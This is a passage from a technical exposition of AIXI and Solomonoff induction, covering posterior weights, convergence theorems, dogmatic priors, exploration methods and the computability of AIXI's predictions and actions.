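Most of the proof carries over. Write *e*<sub>1:*t*</sub> for the percepts and *a*<sub>1:*t*</sub> for the actions of the first *t* cycles, and let the machines read the actions from a separate tape. The header of a program is the same whatever the agent does, so the sum splits as before:

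$$M(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})\;=\;\sum_i 2^{-\ell(I(i))}\,\lambda_{T_i}(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

The double bar means "given the actions", without treating the actions as something to predict.

We still need to check whether every lower semicomputable semimeasure with actions comes from some machine that reads actions and coin flips. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter wrote that he had to show this, together with a condition on the machine's length, but that it "will not be done here". He claimed only that the two sums agree up to a constant factor. Wyeth and Hutter made no stronger claim in their 2025 paper on embeddedness.

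The construction for sequences seems to extend to environments with actions. Without actions, the machine reserves a set of coin-flip sequences for each string. The set's size equals the string's probability, and the set lies inside the one reserved for the shorter string before it. With actions, the machine can reserve sets separately for each possible action. The same coin flips may then lead to sunshine after one action and rain after another, which causes no conflict because the agent takes only one of them. The set reserved for the history is also large enough, because for each action separately, the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to at most the probability of the history. A full proof would have to show that these conditions hold at every stage of the approximation from below.

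It may not be safe to apply the theorem by treating actions and percepts as one long sequence. Any hypothesis with actions can be turned into a semimeasure over such sequences, for instance by giving every action the same probability. But according to Wyeth and Hutter, their general correspondence between the two kinds of object does not seem to hold when both must be lower semicomputable.

The noisy sensor example still holds. If a computer can calculate a noisy law's probabilities to any desired precision, you can build the machine directly by comparing coin flips with those probabilities, as in the example of the 10 per cent error rate. That machine has a header, so the law has a positive weight in AIXI's sum. It remains to be proved that the two sums match exactly across the whole class, which includes hypotheses whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below.

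Later papers often avoid the question by starting from the mixture. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) defines ξ as the sum of all lower semicomputable hypotheses with actions, weighted by 2<sup>−*K*(ν)</sup>, and calls it "analogous to" Solomonoff's prior. This definition includes noisy hypotheses in the agent's beliefs, so no theorem is needed to show that they belong there.

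### The posterior weight of a noisy hypothesis

In the probabilistic form, a hypothesis ν with prior weight *w*<sub>ν</sub> has, after *t* cycles, the posterior weight

$$w_\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})\;=\;w_\nu\,\frac{\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})}{\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})}$$

This is Bayes' rule again, with the probability that the mixture gave to the percepts as the divisor. (Wyeth and Hutter's equation for the posterior weights in their joint variant, as printed, lacks the prior weight, although the line before it requires one.)

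The formula also works one cycle at a time. Each new percept multiplies a hypothesis's weight by the probability the hypothesis gave to that percept, divided by the probability the mixture gave to it. Suppose it rains, and the hypothesis gave rain a probability of 0.1. If the mixture gave rain 0.3, the hypothesis's weight falls to a third of what it was. If the mixture gave rain only 0.05, the weight doubles, because the other hypotheses, on average, gave rain an even lower probability.

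Invented program lengths show how this plays out over the 100 observations. Let the law without errors take 20 bits, the law with a 10 per cent error rate 40 bits, and the fair coin 10 bits:

| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Prior weight × probability of the data |
|---|---|---|
| The law without errors | 2<sup>−20</sup> | 0 |
| The law with a 10% error rate | 2<sup>−40</sup> | 2<sup>−86.9</sup> |
| A fair coin | 2<sup>−10</sup> | 2<sup>−110</sup> |

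The noisy law starts with a millionth of the weight of the law without errors and a billionth of the weight of the coin. The first error removes the law without errors. The noisy law gains about 0.53 bits per observation on the coin if the errors are evenly spread, so their weights are equal after about 57 observations. After 100, the noisy law has about nine million times the coin's weight.

A hypothesis's posterior weight is its prior weight multiplied by one factor for each percept. Since every prior weight is positive, the posterior weight reaches zero if and only if the hypothesis gave probability zero to something that happened. The weight of a deterministic program reaches zero at its first wrong output, whereas the weight of a law with an error rate of one in a million falls by about 20 bits with each error but never reaches zero.

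A stochastic hypothesis can still be eliminated. If it allows errors only in even-numbered cycles, an error in cycle 7 sets its weight to zero.

### How both descriptions of AIXI can be right

Both accounts of learning appear on the web page for *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (Yudkowsky, 2021). One character in the dialogue explains the method as Bayesian updating on a mixture of all computable probability distributions, which is the weighted sum over distributions. In a comment below the dialogue, a reader who signs as gjm sketches a bounded version that runs all programs up to a given length for a limited number of steps and checks whether their output is consistent with the observations. This version covers a finite part of the sum over programs.

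Directly after his 2012 sentence about "eliminating" programs, Hutter offers the same reconciliation. He writes that noisy environments are "just mixtures of deterministic environments" and are therefore included automatically, and he cites the equivalence theorem. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) states that an agent that weighs only deterministic programs acts exactly like one that weighs a much larger set of environments, including random ones. When the programs take actions as inputs, this exact equivalence depends on the unfinished step in the proof.

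The two descriptions define a hypothesis differently. If a hypothesis is a complete program, with every random bit written out, AIXI learns by elimination alone. If a hypothesis is only the instructions, with the random bits left to chance, its weight rises and falls by Bayes' rule as observations rule out some of the possible values of those bits. A comment on LessWrong suggests that theories in physics correspond to the instructions. Quantum mechanics, for example, would be the first part of a program, which turns the random bits that follow it into observations with the right probabilities.

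AIXI's choice of action depends only on the total, so how you divide the total into hypotheses doesn't affect the choice. AIXI therefore never has to decide whether the world is random or follows a deterministic rule with a long list of hidden bits.

Even in the probabilistic form, the way the mixture is divided into hypotheses is partly a matter of choice, and a hypothesis's posterior weight depends on that division. For example, the universal mixture ξ is itself lower semicomputable, so it is one of the hypotheses in its own sum. As a hypothesis, it always gives the data the same probability as the whole mixture, so its posterior weight always equals its prior weight.

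The equality also relies on programs of unlimited length. A program that encodes a noisy law together with its random outcomes must grow with the history, so it eventually exceeds any fixed length limit.

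## How fast do wrong hypotheses lose influence, and which never do?

A stochastic hypothesis can predict badly for a long time without reaching weight zero, so its influence depends on how fast its weight shrinks relative to its rivals. Take two hypotheses μ and ν. In the formula for the posterior weight, both have the same divisor, the probability that the mixture gave to the percepts. Dividing one weight by the other removes it, and taking logarithms turns the remaining products into sums:

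$$\log_2\frac{w_\mu(\text{after cycle }t)}{w_\nu(\text{after cycle }t)}\;=\;\log_2\frac{w_\mu(\text{before})}{w_\nu(\text{before})}\;+\;\log_2\frac{\mu(e_t)}{\nu(e_t)}$$

Here μ(*e<sub>t</sub>*) and ν(*e<sub>t</sub>*) are the probabilities of the new percept under the two hypotheses, given the history and the latest action. The other hypotheses in the mixture do not affect this ratio.

Suppose a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, and the program for this true hypothesis is 10 bits longer than the program for a fair coin. The true hypothesis then starts with about a thousandth of the fair coin's weight. Each head shifts the log-ratio of their weights by log<sub>2</sub>(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits, towards the true hypothesis, and each tail shifts it by about 2.32 bits towards the fair coin. The true hypothesis gains an average of 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 ≈ 0.53 bits per flip, so the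 two weights are equal after about 19 flips.

That figure is an average, and luck matters at first. After 19 flips, the true hypothesis is ahead only if at most one flip has landed tails, which has a probability of 42 per cent. After 40 flips, it is ahead with a probability of 96 per cent.

A hypothesis that has scored badly can recover. If the first three flips are tails, the true hypothesis loses a factor of 125 relative to the fair coin, but nine heads in a row more than make up for it. But the first tail eliminates a deterministic program that predicts heads every time.

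The true hypothesis's average gain over a wrong one depends on how much their predictions differ. If the true chance of heads is 90 per cent, the true hypothesis gains only about 0.00076 bits per flip over one that puts the chance at 89 per cent, so it needs about 1,300 flips to gain one bit. The wrong hypothesis keeps its influence for a long time, but its predictions are off by only one percentage point.

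### Solomonoff's convergence theorem

Solomonoff's theorem of 1978 limits the total damage that all the wrong hypotheses together can do to the predictions. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, gives it for sequences of bits. The condition is that the sequence comes from a probability distribution μ that a program can compute to any desired precision. The bits need not be independent, and each may depend on all the bits before it. If *M* is Solomonoff's prior, then

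$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}\Big[\big(M(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)+O(1)$$

Here *x*<sub><*t*</sub> denotes the bits before step *t*, **E** is the average over the sequences that μ generates, and *K*(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ. The last term is a constant that depends on the universal machine but not on the data. Since the infinite sum is finite, the difference between the predicted and the true probability tends to zero with probability one.

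The proof rests on the fact that the mixture is never smaller than the truth multiplied by its prior weight. The mixture ξ contains μ with weight 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup>, and none of its other terms is negative, so

$$\xi(x)\;\ge\;2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x)\qquad\text{for every string }x$$

The logarithm of μ(*x*)/ξ(*x*) therefore stays at or below *K*(μ) ln 2, however long the data run. It is a sum with one term per step, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that μ and ξ gave to the bit that occurred. On average, each term is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities for the next bit. The expected sum of these squared differences is therefore at most half the limit, which is the bound for ξ. The constant allows for replacing ξ with *M*.

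If the true hypothesis takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total expected squared error is at most about 347, up to the constant. The expected number of steps with an error of 0.1 or more is therefore at most about 35,000, even in an infinite sequence.

The 2007 chapter gives a related limit on the extra errors a predictor makes by using the mixture instead of μ, when its actions do not change the data. Suppose a predictor that knows μ would average 100,000 errors in a million predictions. By Hutter's bound, a predictor that uses the mixture would average at most about 18,000 more if the shortest description of μ is 1,000 bits long. The excess grows no faster than the square root of the number of errors made by the predictor that knows μ, so the excess per prediction tends to zero.

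The posterior need not settle on the true program. If two hypotheses give the same probability to every percept, the log-ratio of their weights changes by log 1 = 0 in each cycle, so the weights keep their initial proportion forever. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues point out in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) that the posterior concentrates on environments that are indistinguishable from the true one, but generally not on the true one alone.

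The true hypothesis, however, keeps some of its weight. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) proves that its posterior weight stays above some positive level with probability one. The proof uses the ratio of the probability the mixture assigns to the data to the probability the true hypothesis assigns to it. This ratio equals the true hypothesis's prior weight divided by its posterior weight. When the true hypothesis generates the data, the ratio never rises on average, whatever the data so far. A standard inequality then implies that the chance of the true hypothesis ever falling to a thousandth of its prior weight is at most one in a thousand.

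### Actions the agent never tries

When the agent acts, the mixture still converges on the true probabilities, but only for percepts that follow the actions the agent takes. To choose well, the agent also needs good predictions about the actions it rejects. Hutter, who raised this problem in 2007, calls an environment "uniform" if the prediction error for untried actions is never more than a fixed multiple of the error for the action taken. He acknowledges that some relevant environments are not uniform.

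A wrong hypothesis can keep its influence if the agent never takes an action that would test it. In an invented example, an agent can pull one of two levers, and two hypotheses remain. Under both, the left lever gives a reward of 0.5 each time. The right lever gives 1 each time under hypothesis A and 0 under hypothesis B, and B has three times the weight of A. As long as the agent pulls only the left lever, A and B predict every percept equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays the same.

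With *m* cycles remaining, always pulling the left lever earns 0.5*m*. Pulling the right lever once and then using the better lever earns an expected ¼ × *m* + ¾ × 0.5(*m* − 1), or 0.625*m* − 0.375. This is more than 0.5*m* when more than three cycles remain, so AIXI then tests the right lever and eliminates whichever hypothesis is false.

If, under B, one pull of the right lever also stops the left lever from ever paying again, testing is worth only 0.25*m*, which is less than 0.5*m* for every *m*. AIXI then never pulls the right lever, however long it lives. If A is true, AIXI never finds out, and B survives because the loss it predicts keeps AIXI from running the test.

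Hutter illustrates an irreversible choice with two possible environments, each with a heaven and a hell. The agent can take action 0 or 1. In one environment, starting with action 0 gives a reward of 1 in every cycle, while starting with action 1 gives 0 in every cycle. In the other, the effects are swapped. Only the first action affects the rewards in either environment.

An agent that knows its environment earns a total reward of *m* over a lifetime of *m* cycles. An agent that doesn't know earns nothing in one of the two environments, whichever first action it chooses, so no policy can come close to the best possible average reward in both. The exact-match test eliminates the false environment after the first reward, but by then the agent can no longer use the knowledge.

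Even when mistakes are reversible, learning by acting can be far slower than learning to predict. In another of Hutter's examples, one of *N* actions always earns 1 and the others earn 0. Each wrong guess may eliminate only one hypothesis, so for any order of guessing there is an environment in which the agent fails *N* − 1 times, or about a million times if the right action takes 20 bits to specify. An agent that passively predicts a deterministic sequence makes at most 20 outright mistakes when the true hypothesis takes 20 bits to specify, because each one removes at least half the remaining weight.

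### The dogmatic prior

The lever example needed a prior that favoured the ruinous hypothesis. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a universal prior can similarly make AIXI follow any computable policy, however bad, as long as the policy is expected to earn a little reward.

Their construction uses rewards between 0 and 1, and it scales the value of a policy (its expected discounted reward) to lie between 0 and 1 as well. Choose a computable policy π, such as "always do nothing", a universal mixture ξ and a small number ε. Then define a hypothesis ν. As long as every action is the one π would take, ν gives percepts the same probabilities as ξ. From the first different action onwards, it predicts a reward of 0 in every cycle, which the paper calls hell. The new mixture is

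$$\xi'\;:=\;\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

ν is a proper universal mixture. A program can approximate ν from below because it can approximate ξ and compute π. Every hypothesis still has a positive weight because it had one in ξ. Leike and Hutter call the prior for ν the dogmatic prior.

The theorem covers every history in which the agent has followed π so far. If the value of continuing with π, calculated with ξ, exceeds ε, π's next action is the only optimal action for an AIXI that uses ξ'.

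Along such a history, ν and ξ have given every percept the same probability, so their weights are still in the ratio 1 to ε, or 1/(1+ε) and ε/(1+ε) of the total. An action that departs from π has value 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its value in the new mixture is at most ε/(1+ε). That is less than ε, while the value of continuing with π is more than ε. With ε = 0.01, ν holds 99 per cent of the weight, and AIXI keeps doing nothing as long as it expects doing nothing to be worth more than 0.01.

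More data do not help, because each new percept leaves the log-ratio between ν and ξ unchanged. As long as the agent follows π, the predictions of ξ' are identical to those of ξ, so the dogmatic agent predicts the percepts it receives exactly as well as an agent with the original mixture. After a departure from π, ν gives probability zero to any reward other than 0, so one departure followed by a single positive reward would eliminate ν, but AIXI does not depart from π.

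Leike and Hutter apply this to predicting bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess. If π gets only every third bit right, an AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior also gets only a third right, which is worse than guessing at random. The effect disappears if the agent maximizes only the next reward, because later punishment then doesn't affect its choices.

A second construction in the paper, the indifference prior, makes every policy equally good for an agent with a fixed lifetime of *m* cycles. The universal machine reads *m* extra bits at the start of each program and uses them to flip or keep the agent's first *m* binary actions before the environment receives them. All patterns of flips have the same weight, so whatever the agent has observed, its next action is as likely to be flipped as kept, and both actions have the same expected reward.

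In prediction, changing the universal machine adds at most a constant to the error bound. Leike and Hutter prove that no comparable bound limits the effect on AIXI's behaviour. They calculate that when ε is 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run the original machine's programs, yet switching to it can fix the agent's behaviour for as long as π keeps earning reward.

The proof above relies on the mixture being one of its own hypotheses, but removing the mixture from the class would not solve the problem, because *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the theorem to classes without it. Each environment in the class has a partner that behaves identically while the agent follows π but sends the agent to hell if it ever departs from π. The dogmatic prior gives the partner much more weight than the original.

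### In what sense AIXI is optimal

In 2007 Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal, meaning that no other agent would learn significantly faster across all environments. Genewein and colleagues state the narrower claim that survives, which is that no agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior, but AIXI does not earn the most in every environment. This is also true of an AIXI with a dogmatic prior, so it is no reason to trust the prior.

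Hutter's 2002 paper offers a criterion, Pareto optimality, that seems not to depend on the weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI meets this criterion because its policy has the highest possible weighted sum of values, and all the weights are positive, so a policy that was never worse and sometimes better would need an even higher sum.

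Pareto optimality is a weak criterion because every policy meets it when the class includes all computable environments, even a policy that always does nothing. Leike and Hutter prove this by constructing an environment for any given policy and any rival. The environment reproduces a history up to a point where the two policies choose different actions, then gives a reward of 1 forever after the given policy's action and 0 forever after any other. The rival does worse in this environment, so it cannot be at least as good in all of them.

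A stricter version, balanced Pareto optimality, compares weighted gains with weighted losses. It does distinguish between policies, but the weights come from the prior, so a dogmatic prior makes the policy it gives an advantage to look nearly optimal.

Hutter has a stronger result for smaller classes of environments. If some policy's average reward approaches the best possible average in every environment of a class, then so does the average reward of the policy that maximises expected reward under a mixture over that class. The proof uses a policy's shortfall, the amount by which its value in an environment falls below the best possible. The mixture's policy has the smallest weighted sum of shortfalls of any policy, so its sum becomes negligible if the first policy's does. Its shortfall in the true environment is at most that sum divided by that environment's weight in the mixture.

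The theorem applies to ergodic Markov decision processes. In these environments, the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action, and some policy can visit every state again and again. In the discounted version, the agent must also look further ahead as it ages. An environment with a hell that the agent can never leave is not ergodic, so the dogmatic construction cannot be used in this class. The theorem does not extend to the class of all computable environments, because the heaven-and-hell pair shows that no policy succeeds in all of them.

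### Forcing the agent to explore

Leike and Hutter trace the problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting reward early, when it still relies heavily on its prior, so the prior's biases can persist. They also cite Laurent Orseau, who had shown that AIXI does not eventually act optimally in every computable environment. One remedy is to change how the agent acts without changing the hypotheses or their weights.

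Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, does this by drawing one hypothesis at random in proportion to the posterior weights. The agent follows the best policy for that hypothesis for long enough to cover nearly all of the discounted reward, then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that its expected shortfall tends to zero in every environment of a countable class, provided the class contains the true one. The true hypothesis keeps a positive weight, so the agent continues to draw it and try its best policy. Under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, about one early draw in a hundred would pick a hypothesis other than ν, and the best policies for some of those hypotheses would depart from π.

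The guarantee still allows infinitely many bad mistakes, as long as their probability tends to zero. In one of the paper's examples, a rewarding path may open after step *k*, for any *k*, or never. A failed attempt at step *t* eliminates the hypotheses in which the path has already opened, but infinitely many hypotheses in which it opens later remain. If the path never opens, the agent keeps giving up reward to look for it.

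An agent can also fail to eliminate wrong hypotheses because testing them would lose more reward than it could gain. For example, an agent might face one of *n* possible slot machines, each with *n* + 1 arms. The first arm always pays 1 − ε, one other arm, different for each machine, pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. An agent that maximises expected reward under the mixture pulls the first arm forever and never learns which machine it has. Leike and colleagues calculate that it loses ε*n* over *n* pulls, while Thompson sampling loses about *n*/2. For *n* = 100 and ε = 0.01, the losses are 1 and 50.

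Traps are worse, because an agent that is guaranteed to find every hidden reward has to enter every trap that might contain one. Once it is caught, all its actions are equally bad, so it counts as acting optimally from then on. Leike and colleagues therefore also assume that the agent can recover most of the value after any mistake. Under this assumption and some conditions on discounting, the reward the agent loses per cycle relative to the best policy chosen with knowledge of the environment tends to zero.

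BayesExp, an agent Tor Lattimore defined in 2013, instead has phases in which it seeks as much information as possible. Its shortfall, averaged over time, tends to zero for any universal prior. But Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

### Choosing a better prior

The other remedy is to exclude bad priors. Leike and Hutter regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural, but there is no agreed definition of a natural one. They describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller to find a neutral standard, a stable distribution over universal machines based on how easily the machines simulate one another. He found that no such distribution exists.

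Another proposal is to require short translations between the chosen machine and a reference machine, in both directions. This shifts the problem to choosing the reference machine, and it still permits simple dogmas. The dogmatic machine can run the reference machine's programs with a few extra bits, and the length of the translation in the other direction depends mainly on the reference machine, ε and the policy π. If the policy is "always do nothing", it adds very little to that length.

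The problem was still open a decade later. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats that a bad universal prior can keep AIXI from ever acting optimally, and recommends adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling. The same year, Wyeth and Hutter wrote that objective guarantees of optimality or convergence remain difficult to prove for agents meant to succeed across a vast range of environments.

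## Can the weights be computed at all?

You can find out in finite time that a program passes the exact-match test, or that it fails by printing a wrong percept or halting too early. But if a program keeps running without printing anything more, no general method can determine whether it will eventually print the right percept. This is a version of the halting problem. The test is therefore semi-decidable, meaning you can confirm every pass but not every failure.

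In the earlier example, running the programs for three cycles confirms the combined weight of 3/64 for "repeat" and "switch", but it does not settle whether to count the 1/64 of the fifth program, which prints nothing after its first two percepts. An observer who only runs the programs knows that the mixture is either 3/64 or 4/64, and running them longer does not show which. Someone might prove, by studying the fifth program, that it will never print again, but no method can settle this question for every program.

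### An estimate that only rises

To estimate the mixture over all programs, you can run them in parallel for more and more steps and add 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup> whenever a program *q* finishes printing the history. The estimate never falls and gets arbitrarily close to the true value, so the mixture is lower semicomputable. You can also calculate an upper bound by subtracting from one the weight of all programs that have visibly failed. But this bound falls only to the true value plus the weight of the programs that run forever without finishing the history or visibly failing, so the estimate and the bound never meet.

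No program can compute *M*, Solomonoff's prior. Leike and Hutter (2017) give a short proof in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*. Suppose a program could compute *M*. Another program could then print a sequence of bits by always choosing a next bit to which *M* gives a probability of at most ½. *M* would therefore give the first *t* bits of this sequence a probability of at most 2<sup>−*t*</sup>. But if the program that prints the sequence is, say, 500 bits long, *M* must give every initial part of the sequence a probability of at least 2<sup>−500</sup>. These two bounds contradict each other once the sequence reaches 501 bits.

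Prediction needs the ratio of two values of *M*. The estimates of both values rise as the search continues, but their ratio can move either way. Suppose the programs found so far that fit the history have a total weight of 0.10, and those that also print A next have a weight of 0.08. The estimated probability of A is then 80 per cent. If the search finds another 0.10 of programs that fit the history but have not yet printed anything further, the estimate falls to 40 per cent. If some of these, with a weight of 0.04, later print A, it rises to 60 per cent. The estimates converge on the right value, so the prediction is limit-computable, but there is no way to tell when they are close to it.

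Leike and Hutter also show, with a proof by Tom Sterkenburg, that no program can approximate these predictions from below. If a program could, it could also search for a continuation after which *M* gives the bit 0 a probability above ½, append a 1, and start searching again. The search always succeeds, because a long enough run of zeros makes another zero likely. The result is a computable sequence in which *M* gives infinitely many bits a probability below ½. This contradicts Solomonoff's theorem, by which *M*'s probability for the next bit of a computable sequence tends to one.

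The posterior weight of a hypothesis is also a ratio. Once a deterministic program has reproduced the history, its weight is fixed at 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup>, but the estimated total keeps rising as slower programs also reproduce it, so the estimate of the first program's posterior weight can only fall. If "repeat" finishes first, its share is estimated at 100 per cent until "switch" also finishes, when the estimate falls to 67 per cent.

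### Scoring by probability computes the same function

Probabilistic scoring has the same problem, even though it multiplies weights by probabilities and does not check whether a program will print. Wood and colleagues proved that the weighted sum over distributions and the sum over programs define the same class of priors, so a procedure that computed the first would also compute a sum over programs, which is impossible. The unfinished step for hypotheses with actions does not matter here, because Leike and Hutter prove their results about AIXI directly for the weighted sum.

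In this form, the problem of silent programs recurs inside the hypotheses. AIXI's class includes hypotheses whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below. If such a program currently gives a percept a probability of at least 0.3, that lower bound may rise later or stay at 0.3 forever.

Restricting the class to hypotheses with fully computable probabilities would remove this uncertainty, but no program can list exactly those hypotheses. If one could, a weighted sum over the list would be computable. A program could then generate a sequence by always choosing a next bit that is no more probable than the other under that sum. This sequence is itself a computable hypothesis, so it would be on the list with a positive weight, which would lead to the earlier contradiction. Any computable mixture therefore leaves out some computable environments.

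The mixture would be harder to compute if each hypothesis were defined by its probabilities for the next percept. AIXI's hypotheses assign probabilities to whole sequences of percepts, and a program can approximate these probabilities from below. Leike and Hutter point out that if the class instead contained every hypothesis whose next-percept probabilities a program can approximate from below, the mixture would no longer be lower semicomputable, meaning that no program could approximate it from below.

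### Levels of uncomputability

The arithmetical hierarchy sorts questions by how far they are from being computable. Its higher levels refer to a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a given program ever halts.

| Level | What is possible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ<sub>1</sub> (computable) | A program finds the answer and stops | Does *q* print these percepts within 1,000 steps? |
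| Σ<sub>1</sub> | A program can confirm every "yes", but not every "no" | Does *q* ever print these percepts? |
| Δ<sub>2</sub> (limit-computable) | A program changes its answer finitely often and ends on the right one, with no signal that it has done so | Is the probability that the next bit is 1 above 0.6? |
| Π<sub>2</sub> | A program with a halting oracle can confirm every "no", but not every "yes" | Does *q* go on printing forever? |
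| Δ<sub>3</sub> | As for Δ<sub>2</sub>, but the program needs a halting oracle | Is the probability that the next bit is 1 above 0.6, counting only programs that print forever? |

Δ<sub>2</sub> is the highest level that an ordinary computer can approach. Δ<sub>4</sub> is one level above Δ<sub>3</sub> and needs a stronger oracle, one that answers Π<sub>2</sub> questions. A problem is "hard" for a level if a solution to it would answer every question at that level. For instance, the actions of a Σ<sub>1</sub>-hard agent would reveal whether any given program halts.

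The last example in the table shows why removing silent programs from the mixture doesn't help. To keep only the programs that print forever, you have to know which ones do, which is a Π<sub>2</sub> question. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* proves that, for a specially chosen universal machine, the resulting mixture is not even limit-computable. In the proof, a program prints another 0 each time it completes one of an endless series of searches, so its weight counts only if every search succeeds. Solomonoff's rescaling, which keeps the silent programs, leaves predictions limit-computable.

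### How hard it is to find AIXI's action

AIXI has to compare expected rewards as well as predict, and how hard this is to compute depends on whether the definition of value includes rewards that arrive before the percepts stop. The recursive definition includes them. The iterative definition, which Hutter used in his 2005 book, includes only rewards from histories that last until cycle *m*. With an infinite horizon, *m* grows without limit, so only histories that never end count.

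*On the Computability of AIXI* gives separate results for a finite lifetime and for an infinite future with discounted rewards. It also considers an agent whose expected reward is within some small ε of the best possible. Each cell below gives an upper bound on the difficulty, followed by a lower bound.

| Definition of value | Horizon | Exact AIXI | AIXI within ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | Finite or infinite | Δ<sub>3</sub>, Σ<sub>1</sub>-hard | Δ<sub>2</sub>, Σ<sub>1</sub>-hard |
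| Iterative | Finite | Δ<sub>3</sub>, Σ<sub>1</sub>-hard | Δ<sub>2</sub>, Σ<sub>1</sub>-hard |
| Iterative | Infinite | Δ<sub>4</sub>, Π<sub>2</sub>-hard | Δ<sub>3</sub>, Π<sub>2</sub>-hard |

The finite-horizon results are about a general method that takes any lifetime *m* as input. A fixed lifetime allows only finitely many policies, so some finite table lists all of AIXI's actions, although we may not know which one.

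The lower bounds hold for specially chosen universal machines. For universal machines in general, Leike and Hutter prove only that exact AIXI is not computable. If it were, a computable environment could simulate AIXI, give a reward of 0 while the agent acts as AIXI would, and give 1 forever after the first departure. This environment has some positive weight *w* in the mixture. As AIXI learns that its policy earns no reward, the reward it expects falls below *w*. But departing from the policy has an expected reward of at least *w*, so AIXI would depart from it, which is a contradiction.

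Even a nearly optimal agent is not computable in general. Leike and Hutter construct a mixture dominated by one hypothesis, under which the agent at some point chooses between two actions. The first gives a reward of ½ forever. The second gives a reward of 1 forever if a certain search succeeds, and otherwise the percepts stop. The expected rewards of the two actions always differ by at least 1/8, so any agent within 1/9 of the optimum must choose the better action, and its choice reveals whether the search succeeds.

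Planning alone is much easier. If the agent knows its environment, which is computable and never stops, a program can calculate a policy within ε of the best. The program can ignore the distant future because discounting makes it nearly worthless. Exact optimality has only a Δ<sub>2</sub> upper bound even in this case, because the agent may have to decide whether two actions are exactly equally good.

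### Does the calculation settle on an action?

In his 2007 chapter, Hutter writes that AIXI's action is "still approximable", meaning that an algorithm can produce a sequence of actions that eventually settles on the right one. *On the Computability of AIXI*, which he co-wrote, states in its abstract that AIXI is not limit-computable and therefore "cannot be approximated using finite computation". The two claims can both be right because they rest on different assumptions.

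Hutter's formula has a finite horizon and omits the denominator, so if rewards are never negative, a program can approximate each action's value from below. In the earlier example with a final choice between left and right, left is worth 0.125 and right about 0.28. If the 3-bit program finishes first, the estimates are 0.125 for left and 0 for right, and the calculation picks left. When the 4-bit program finishes, the estimate for right rises to about 0.19, and the calculation switches to right. Left never gets above 0.125, so the choice won't change again. An observer can't know this, because a program that has produced no output so far might still add to left's value.

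This argument works only if one action is strictly better than the others. If two actions are both worth exactly 0.25, their estimated values may keep overtaking each other, so that the calculation never settles on one. Hutter suggests breaking ties by choosing the first policy in alphabetical order, but a program can't apply this rule without knowing that there is a tie.

Leike and Hutter use a tie-breaking rule to construct an environment in which the exactly optimal policy is Π<sub>2</sub>-hard. One action, β, leads to a reward of 1 forever. The other, α, is equally good if all of infinitely many searches succeed and worse if any fails. The rule selects α in a tie, so the agent takes α only if all the searches succeed. An agent that always took β would do just as well and be trivial to compute, so all the difficulty comes from the tie-breaking rule.

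A small tolerance removes the problem. The calculation can keep its current choice until another action looks better by more than a fixed margin. As the estimates converge, the switching stops, and the final choice is at most that margin worse than the best action. If the margins shrink fast enough from cycle to cycle, the total loss stays below ε. Because ε can also shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate, *On the Computability of AIXI* calls the restriction to near-optimal policies "not very restrictive".

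With an infinite horizon, the tolerance is enough only under the recursive definition, where looking further ahead can only add rewards, so the estimates still rise towards the true value. Under the iterative definition, looking further ahead can also remove rewards, because an environment that has given high rewards for a million cycles contributes nothing to the value if it stops in the next one. No tolerance helps in this case, because the agent has to determine which environments continue forever, which is a Π<sub>2</sub> question.

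The iterative definition also fails to measure expected reward correctly. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and the environment then stops, while the other gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment continues forever without further reward. An agent using the iterative definition chooses the reward of 0.01. Leike and Hutter therefore regard the recursive definition as arguably the correct one.

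The table does not fully support the flat statement that AIXI is not limit-computable. Π<sub>2</sub>-hardness rules out limit-computability, but for AIXI it appears only in the row for the iterative definition with an infinite horizon. In the other rows, the lower bound for exact AIXI is Σ<sub>1</sub>-hardness, which some limit-computable problems, including the halting problem, also have. The environment with α and β shows that ties can produce Π<sub>2</sub>-hardness, but it is not AIXI's mixture. If AIXI met exact ties after only finitely many histories, a finite list of exceptions would handle them. Leike and Hutter leave open how often ties occur for the iterative agent.

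### Acting on a provisional answer

A limit-computable agent can run as an anytime algorithm, which has a provisional answer whenever you stop it. Adding exploration does not have to remove this property. Leike and Hutter construct a limit-computable version of BayesExp whose average shortfall still tends to zero in every computable environment, under a condition on discounting.

But no program can calculate how long to wait for a good estimate. Suppose one could calculate, for every history, a running time after which the estimated probabilities of the next bit were within 0.1 of *M*'s. Another program could then wait that long and always print the bit with the lower estimate. *M* would give each of these bits a probability of at most 0.6, so its probability for the whole sequence would tend to zero, which is impossible for a sequence that a program prints. Hutter adds that the convergence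 is extremely slow and of no direct practical use.

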